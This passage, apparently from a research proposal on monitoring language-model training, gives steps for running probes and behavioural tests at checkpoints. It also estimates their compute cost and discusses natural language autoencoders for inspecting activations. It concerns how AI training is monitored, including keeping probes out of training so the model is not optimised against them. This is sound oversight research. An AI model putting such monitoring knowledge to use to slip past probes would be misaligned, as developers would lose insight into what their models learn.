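4. At each checkpoint, run the behavioral tests, the realigned and refitted probes, and the control tasks.
5. Record a dated forecast from the probes, and another from only the loss, test scores and output probabilities.
6. Keep the probes out of training and out of decisions about training.

The second forecast in step 5 needs strong output measures. Ravulapalli and Chadha compared decoders on the last Pythia-1.4B checkpoint's mistakes. A decoder that used only the model's scores for the 25 candidate answers found the right answer 18% of the time, and one that used the final activations found it 14% of the time. The two did not differ detectably in loss.

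The compute estimates below assume that training takes six arithmetic operations per weight per token, that running the model takes two, and that a processor sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Each small model has a billion weights and trains on 20 billion tokens, and the main run uses 15 trillion tokens.

| Item | Quantity | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saved weights | 100 checkpoints | 13 terabytes |
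| Saved activations | 100,000 positions, 4 layers, 100 checkpoints | 0.7 terabytes |
| Computing activations | 1 million tokens at each checkpoint | 9 processor-hours |
| Small models | 60 without the relevant data, 30 with it | 7,500 processor-hours |
| The main run, for comparison | 65 billion weights | 4 million processor-hours |

Real studies use more compute than the third row suggests. Xun's study used about 480 processor-hours for 48 checkpoints of models with up to 12 billion weights, including the editing experiments. At ten processor-hours per checkpoint, 100 checkpoints would take 1,000 processor-hours, and a larger model would take more. Even with the small models included, the total would be well under 1% of the main run's compute. The table covers controls for one ability. Separate controls for 20 abilities would use up to 20 times as much compute, or about 4% of the main run's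 total.

Natural language autoencoders require a lot of compute. Training one for Gemma-3-27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it infeasible to describe every token during a production reinforcement learning run. They report that an autoencoder usually still works after the model is fine-tuned, though they did not study this carefully. A team could therefore train one late in pretraining and use it to describe a few hundred activations when a probe triggers an alarm.

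Staff time may cost more than computing, because people must write the tasks and work out which simpler skills an ability requires. The small models can't show how lead times change with scale, and in Howe's experiments even the learning rate changed them. The first monitored run would therefore mainly help calibrate alarms for the developer's next model.
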